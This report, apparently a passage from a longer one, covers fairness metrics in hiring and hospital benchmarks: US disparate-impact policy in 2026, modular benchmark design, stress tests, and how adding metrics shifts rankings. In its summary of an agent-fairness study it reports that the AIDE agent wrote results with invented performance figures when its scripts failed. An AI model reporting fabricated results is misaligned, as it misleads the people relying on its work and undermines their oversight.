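Defenders of a fixed metric can reply that all of these tricks are easier to spot when everyone must report the same thing. A reader who knows how many people applied, passed each stage and were hired can see the extra 50 men in the first example and the failed test in *Teal*. Without a required metric, the employer could have published nothing, or only its favourable final figures. This argument is persuasive when the full counts must be disclosed, but much weaker when only a single ratio is published, especially one with a pass mark, because a misleading pass may discourage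 people from looking further.

### US policy in December 2026

The federal government is withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability, the legal theory on which the four-fifths rule depends. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the hiring guidelines are unconstitutional.

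The office mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discriminatory. The office adds that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, and that the guidelines require 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation for each type of validation study. In its view, unequal results should matter only when they point to intentional discrimination, and an employer should need only a rational business reason for its practice.

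Supporters of disparate-impact law respond that harmful practices often have no provable intent behind them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance, even though lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The argument is especially strong for machine learning, because a model has no intentions and its developer may not know which groups it disadvantages. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic member of the EEOC, has cited the growing use of biased AI tools as a reason to keep enforcing the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

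The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't change Title VII. Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute in 1991, and workers can still sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII.

The guidelines are close to repeal. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of them in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the White House review of the plan. There was no sign of a final rule by early December. The repeal would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines, and courts could still find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive.

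The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing such cases. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules.

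Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so some of these rules may end up in court.

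### How a change in law affects the metric

A repeal can remove the data used to calculate a selection-rate ratio, even though the formula stays the same. The EEOC (2026) has proposed to end the annual reports in which large employers list their workers by job category, race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas thinks the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Critics say the agency will lose a way to find patterns of discrimination.

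Those reports count current workers, so they can't show what share of applicants an employer selected. A separate plan to end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements matters more for hiring benchmarks, because those records cover applicants by race, sex and ethnicity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect demographic data. A national benchmark could then have good data from a few states and little from the rest.

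The change also makes it legally riskier for an employer to choose a model because it narrows the gap between groups than to measure that gap. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination, but even a neutral-looking decision is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But Title VII still allows a worker to win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity. An employer choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore face a claim whichever one it chose.

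An industry can make its benchmark less vulnerable to such changes if its standard defines the ratio and the required counts but leaves out legal limits such as 80%. Results from before and after a repeal would then remain comparable, and a regulator in Illinois could apply a limit that a federal agency had dropped. But a vendor that reported its ratio only because the law gave customers a reason to ask for it may stop once customers stop asking. Customers who still want the figures would have to require them in their contracts.

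## Adding a new dimension to a modular benchmark

Customers may also want figures that no benchmark in their field reports. For example, a hospital that has always compared readmission tools by race may start to worry about patients from poor neighbourhoods. Luo and colleagues wanted modular benchmarks so that testers could add such a measure without redoing the rest. How easy that is depends on what data the existing parts record.

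### The parts and what they pass on

| Part | What it has to pass on |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Each patient's inputs, recorded outcome and permanent ID |
| Group labels | Each patient's group, the source of the label, and who has none |
| Model interface | A risk score for each ID, and the decision at a stated threshold |
| Metric | A number for any set of patients, or a notice that there are too few |
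| Report | Every group's result, with counts, uncertainty and the version of each part |

The ID matters most because it connects old predictions to facts that testers add later. For example, if testers have kept a score for every patient, they only need to find out where the patients live to work out how well each model performed for those from poor neighbourhoods. They can't do this if they have kept only each model's average score.

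HELM, the Stanford test suite for language models, is a grid in which each row is a scenario, such as summarising news articles, and each column is a type of metric, such as accuracy, fairness or efficiency. The first version had 16 core scenarios and seven types of metric, and its developers could fill 87.5% of the cells. A new metric becomes a new column, with cells left empty for scenarios where it cannot be calculated.

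Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, keeps the metric separate from the groups. Its MetricFrame tool takes the recorded outcomes, the predictions, each person's group and any function that turns outcomes and predictions into a number. It applies the function to everyone together and to each group, and can also give the lowest value, the largest difference and the smallest ratio. For the hospital model from earlier sections, it would return both groups' selection rates and the difference and ratio between them.

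A tester changes the comparison by changing one input. Supplying both race and sex gives a row for every combination of the two. Conditional statistical parity requires first splitting people by another factor, such as whether they were in hospital the year before, and an optional extra input does this.

### A worked example in a clinical benchmark

Suppose several hospitals share a readmission benchmark, now at version 2.3, and want to add an equity metric. They first have to define it. One option is the excess share of missed patients:

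Excess = false-negative rate in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods − false-negative rate everywhere else

If a model misses 30% of returning patients from the poorest areas and 20% of the others, the excess is 10 percentage points. This is an equity metric because the excess is signed and only a positive value counts against the model. MetricFrame's built-in difference is never negative, so the hospitals would have to write their own function to calculate the excess from the group rates. They should also publish both rates so that readers can spot levelling down.

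Next they list the fields the metric needs: the outcome, the decision, the threshold and the deprivation rank of the patient's neighbourhood on the day of admission. Patients without a home have no neighbourhood to rank, so the hospitals could count them with the poorest fifth or report them separately. If the code silently drops them, the metric will leave out some of the people it most concerns.

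The hospitals then publish reference code so that two laboratories with the same predictions get the same answer. They check the code on cases small enough to work out by hand.

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The model flags 6 of 10 returning patients from the poorest areas and 8 of 10 others | +20 points |
| The same data with the two group labels swapped | −20 points |
| The model flags everyone | 0 |
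| No patients from the poorest areas return | "Not available", because 0 would look like a perfect score |

After that, they score the models already on the benchmark. If they kept a prediction for every patient, this takes minutes. Otherwise each vendor has to run its old model again, and some vendors will have replaced theirs. The replaced models keep their earlier results and have a blank in the new column.

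The hospitals can release the result as version 2.4, because the earlier figures still hold. If they had changed the test patients, the definition of readmission or the threshold, old and new results would not be comparable, and the new version should be 3.0.

### When the data lack the labels

Reference code is no help if the dataset doesn't record group membership. MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark made from 75 data-science competitions, has this problem. It tests machine-learning engineering agents, which use a language model to write, run and improve the code for a predictive model. Fourteen of its tasks are medical. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, point out that its melanoma task has no skin-tone labels, so nobody can check whether an agent's model works equally well on light and dark skin.

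The researchers built a separate task from data that did have labels. The agents trained their models on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of more than 17,000 skin images. The researchers then tested the models on 656 images from another set, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured quality by AUROC, and fairness by the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served skin-tone groups.

Two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, each received four versions of the instructions. The first, written as if by a dermatologist, was just a request for a model that could tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The second added a request to be fair across skin tones, the third specified a minimal AUROC gap with no loss of overall performance, and the fourth also suggested techniques such as giving some groups more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times on each version, for 56 runs in all.

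| Instructions | AIDE's code | MLZero's code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input in about half the runs, with no fairness steps |
| "Be fair" | Ignored skin tone | Reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| Named metric | 3 of 7 runs measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 runs reported AUROC by group |
| Suggested techniques | All 7 runs measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 runs reweighted by skin tone |

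More detailed instructions made the agents more likely to work on fairness, but their models did not become fairer. Every agent-built model scored at least 10 AUROC points below a panel of three dermatologists. The agents' models also had much larger gaps between skin tones than the best of three human-designed models. For the darkest skin, their predictions were often close to chance, and reweighting the training images could not fix that.

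Richter and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used a single task, and the agents ran on 2025 OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1, that are now several generations old. The study is better evidence about how to design a benchmark than about what current agents can do. To measure fairness, testers need test data with group labels, not just a sentence about fairness in the task description. They also have to calculate the results themselves, because AIDE still wrote reports with invented performance figures when a bug stopped its scripts from running.

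### Changing the groups, the labels or the type of output

Hospitals that do have labels may still want to compare the same models under several definitions of fairness. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) is a benchmark built for this purpose. It compares methods for reducing bias, such as altering the training data or setting separate thresholds for each group. Of its three replaceable parts, the first supplies the data with people grouped in several ways at once, the second applies the method, and the third evaluates every combination of grouping, fairness measure and type of output.

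It measures unfairness by how far any group's rate is from the overall rate:

Violation = largest value of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|

In the hospital example, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.32 and the overall rate is 0.41, so the violation is 0.22.

The paper also tested a model trained, without bias reduction, to predict who had public health insurance in the US. The model's violation of statistical parity, calculated from its scores, depended heavily on how people were grouped.

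| Grouping | Violation |
|---|---|
| Two groups, advantaged and disadvantaged | 0.046 |
| Each attribute separately, taking the worst result | 0.17 |
| Every combination of attributes | 0.48 |

With a limit of 0.20, the model would pass under the first two groupings and fail under the third. Some of the increase probably comes from chance in small groups. The violation also varied with the type of output. With two groups, it was 0.11 for yes-or-no decisions, more than twice the figure for scores. Defrance and colleagues note that Fairlearn and similar libraries were designed mainly for decisions. A hospital whose nurses see the score itself should therefore check that its benchmark evaluates scores.

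Replacing the test labels can reverse a benchmark's conclusion. One of the six datasets, covering 856 school pupils, has both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the pupils' actual results. Among models trained on the guesses, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on the guesses, which is the trade-off that most studies report, but more accurate when tested on the actual results. This is one small dataset, but it suggests that a benchmark with biased labels can penalise developers for correcting the bias.

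### Checking the quality of a new module

A benchmark that lets anyone propose a module needs a way to decide which modules are good enough. MLCommons, an industry body that runs machine-learning benchmarks, has a system for reviewing scientific benchmarks. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a searchable catalogue to which anyone can submit a benchmark. A working group reviews each submission and gives it up to five points in each of six categories: software, problem specification, dataset, metrics, reference solution and documentation. A benchmark that averages at least 4.5 receives an endorsement.

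For metrics, three of the five points depend on how fully the benchmark defines them, and the other two on how well they capture a solution's performance. This leaves a loophole. A benchmark whose metrics are fully defined but capture nothing useful gets three points for metrics. With full marks elsewhere, it averages 4.67 and earns the endorsement. An industry that copied the system for bias metrics should require a minimum in each category as well as a good average. It would also have to add its own questions about groups, because none of the published criteria mentions them. (The dataset criteria refer to "FAIR" principles, but the letters stand for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.)

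The catalogue's rules on data are stricter. Datasets need version numbers and the scripts that prepared them, and nobody may enrich the data afterwards unless the benchmark allows it. Under such a rule, hospitals that added neighbourhood deprivation to old patient records would create a new version of the dataset, even if no outcome or input had changed. This precaution is sensible because linking records to addresses usually fails for some patients, who may differ from the rest.

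Hawks and colleagues also distinguish a metric, on which solutions compete, from a constraint, which every solution must meet. The same data can support one benchmark that compares accuracy and another that compares speed among models above a minimum accuracy. An industry could treat fairness as either. Fairness as a constraint works like the approach of some medical researchers, who prefer a minimum standard for every group over parity between groups.

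### Test sets from the people affected

An advocacy group that thinks a benchmark overlooks its members could contribute data instead of a formula. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that anyone with an interest in a system, from activists to journalists, should collect real examples that matter to them. Each collection, called a stress test, comes with a required value, usually for accuracy, that the system must meet to pass. A developer can then claim only that a system is fair with respect to a named list of tests.

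To test a tool that predicts hospital readmissions, a homelessness charity could assemble the records of 200 patients without housing who were readmitted within 30 days, and require the tool to flag at least 80% of them. The hospital's main dataset wouldn't need to include housing status, because every patient in the test lacks housing. The charity could also keep the records private so that vendors couldn't tune their models to them.

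The charity's test is still a true-positive rate with a pass mark, so it has the earlier problems. A tool that flags every patient would pass, unless someone added a second test with patients who didn't return. A tool whose true rate is exactly 80% would pass only about half the time. Lopez-Paz and colleagues present stress tests as a complement to fairness metrics and allow a test to use any metric.

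They also acknowledge that outsiders usually can't run a bank's loan model, and that a bad actor could fabricate examples that make a good system fail. A vendor could also quietly replace a model after it fails. To prevent this, they suggest that vendors attach a digital signature that ties each prediction to one version of the model. Signatures would also help a benchmark that has to re-run old models. But a signature alone can't prove that the vendor used the right model to create it, so an independent expert would have to reproduce the process.

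Lopez-Paz and colleagues refuse to combine the results into a single fairness score because they think doing so would cut short the discussion between people with different interests. Most public benchmarks do combine their results, so adding a metric can change which entry ranks first.

### How a new metric changes the ranking

Suppose a benchmark has one metric each for accuracy, calibration and fairness, and ranks models by how many metrics they win. Model A wins on accuracy and calibration and model B wins on fairness, so A leads 2 to 1. The industry then adds two more fairness metrics that almost always rank models the same way as the first. B wins on both and now leads 3 to 2, although neither model has changed and the new metrics add almost no information.

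*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a similar effect in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six test scores for each of 4,576 language models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted much the same ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

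They estimate how many independent things a set of scores measures by splitting the variation between models into separate patterns:

Effective number = 1 / (sum of each pattern's squared share of the variation)

Two equally important patterns give a value of 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, the value is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. The leaderboard's six scores gave 1.7.

An industry could run this check before admitting a metric, but the result depends on which models it includes. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the leaderboard's maths test and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Two fairness metrics that look redundant this year could therefore conflict among next year's models. A low value isn't always a fault, since a benchmark may be meant to measure one thing well.

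### Metrics as voters

Researchers have studied these problems with social choice theory, which concerns how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In a benchmark, the models are the candidates, and the tasks or metrics are the voters. The theory's best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that with at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking while meeting three reasonable conditions. First, if every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking must place X above Y. Second, no single voter may always decide the result. Third, the order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

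HELM's ranking method does not meet the last condition. It ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks.

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
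| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. After model 4 joins, model 2 leads by 19 wins to 16, although the first three models stay in the same order on every task. (The paper's total for model 1 is 17, but these orders give 16.) A vendor could exploit this by entering an extra model that loses to its main product more often than to a rival's product.

Comparing models in pairs and counting the metrics on which each does better avoids this weakness, but the results can form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from HELM's results for formal logic questions, using accuracy, speed and output length as the three metrics. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper reports that such a cycle could be found among the accuracy and efficiency metrics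 for 51 of 57 subjects.

Cycles are much rarer when combinations are not chosen to produce them. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, this method gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Gordienko and colleagues did not include fairness metrics. If those disagree with accuracy as often as efficiency does, adding them would cause more cycles.

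Zhang and Hardt found a similar pattern in 18 benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models. An industry adds an equity metric because the metric measures something that accuracy misses, so it should expect the overall ranking to become less stable.

Model B beats model A because the industry has added voters who agree with one another, which even a perfect voting method would count as a change of opinion. Cycles and interference from other candidates can't explain this result, since there are only two models.

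### Three ways to keep results comparable

The simplest remedy is to publish a profile, which shows every metric side by side with no total. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes such a benchmark, in which users supply their own weights when they compare models. A new metric then affects a model's rank only if a user gives it weight. Buyers can still discard any model that another beats on every metric, as with the face recognition algorithms, but this rules out fewer models as metrics are added. However, journalists and vendors will calculate totals anyway, with whatever weights they like. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, random weights changed the winner in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even weights close to equal changed the winner in 12% of trials.

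A benchmark that needs a total score can fix the weight of each dimension. If accuracy, calibration and fairness each count for a third, three fairness metrics get a ninth each, and A keeps its lead no matter how many fairness metrics the industry adds. The dispute is then about what counts as a dimension. If accuracy and calibration are combined into one "performance" dimension with the same weight as fairness, A and B tie.

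*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) offers a way to set weights without drawing such boundaries. Someone first measures how similar the tasks are, and a formula then makes near-duplicates share their weight while barely affecting distant tasks. The paper proves that suitable formulas exist when the tasks can be placed as points in Euclidean space. But it doesn't specify how to measure similarity, and people would dispute that choice for fairness metrics, just as they might dispute the earlier grouping of statistical parity with equal opportunity.

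| Ranking rule | With three metrics | After adding two near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Every metric counts equally | A leads 2 to 1 | B leads 3 to 2 |
| A third for each dimension | A leads by ⅔ to ⅓ | A leads by ⅔ to ⅓ |
| Half for performance, half for fairness | Tie | Tie |
| Profile with no total | No overall winner | No overall winner, but B wins two more rows |
| Fixed core with optional modules | A leads 2 to 1 | A leads 2 to 1, and B wins both modules |

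The last row is a compromise in which every vendor reports a small core that changes only in major versions, and new metrics start as optional modules outside the ranking. The readmission benchmark could keep its five core items and offer the deprivation metric as a module. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar for standards in general, with general machine-learning rules and separate rules for each industry, so that an industry can update its own rules quickly.

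Modules also let the amount of testing vary with the stakes. ISO/IEC TR 42106, a final draft that went to a vote in December 2025, examines whether benchmarks could vary in this way. It contrasts two systems that use estimates of people's disposable income: a simple one that chooses advertisements and a large neural network that decides on housing loans. Under a core-and-modules design, both systems could report the core metrics, and only the loan system would have to add modules on approvals and interest rates.

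Vendors may skip any optional module on which they do badly, as employers in New York appear to have done with poor audit results. Hospitals can prevent this by making particular modules a condition of purchase. The core can also go out of date, so the industry needs a rule for promoting modules to it. It could review the modules every two years and promote those that have worked on several hospitals' data, have enough patients in each group and still add information about current models. For the first year after a change, testers should score every model on both the old core and the new one, so that buyers can see whether a vendor moved up because its model improved or because the core changed.
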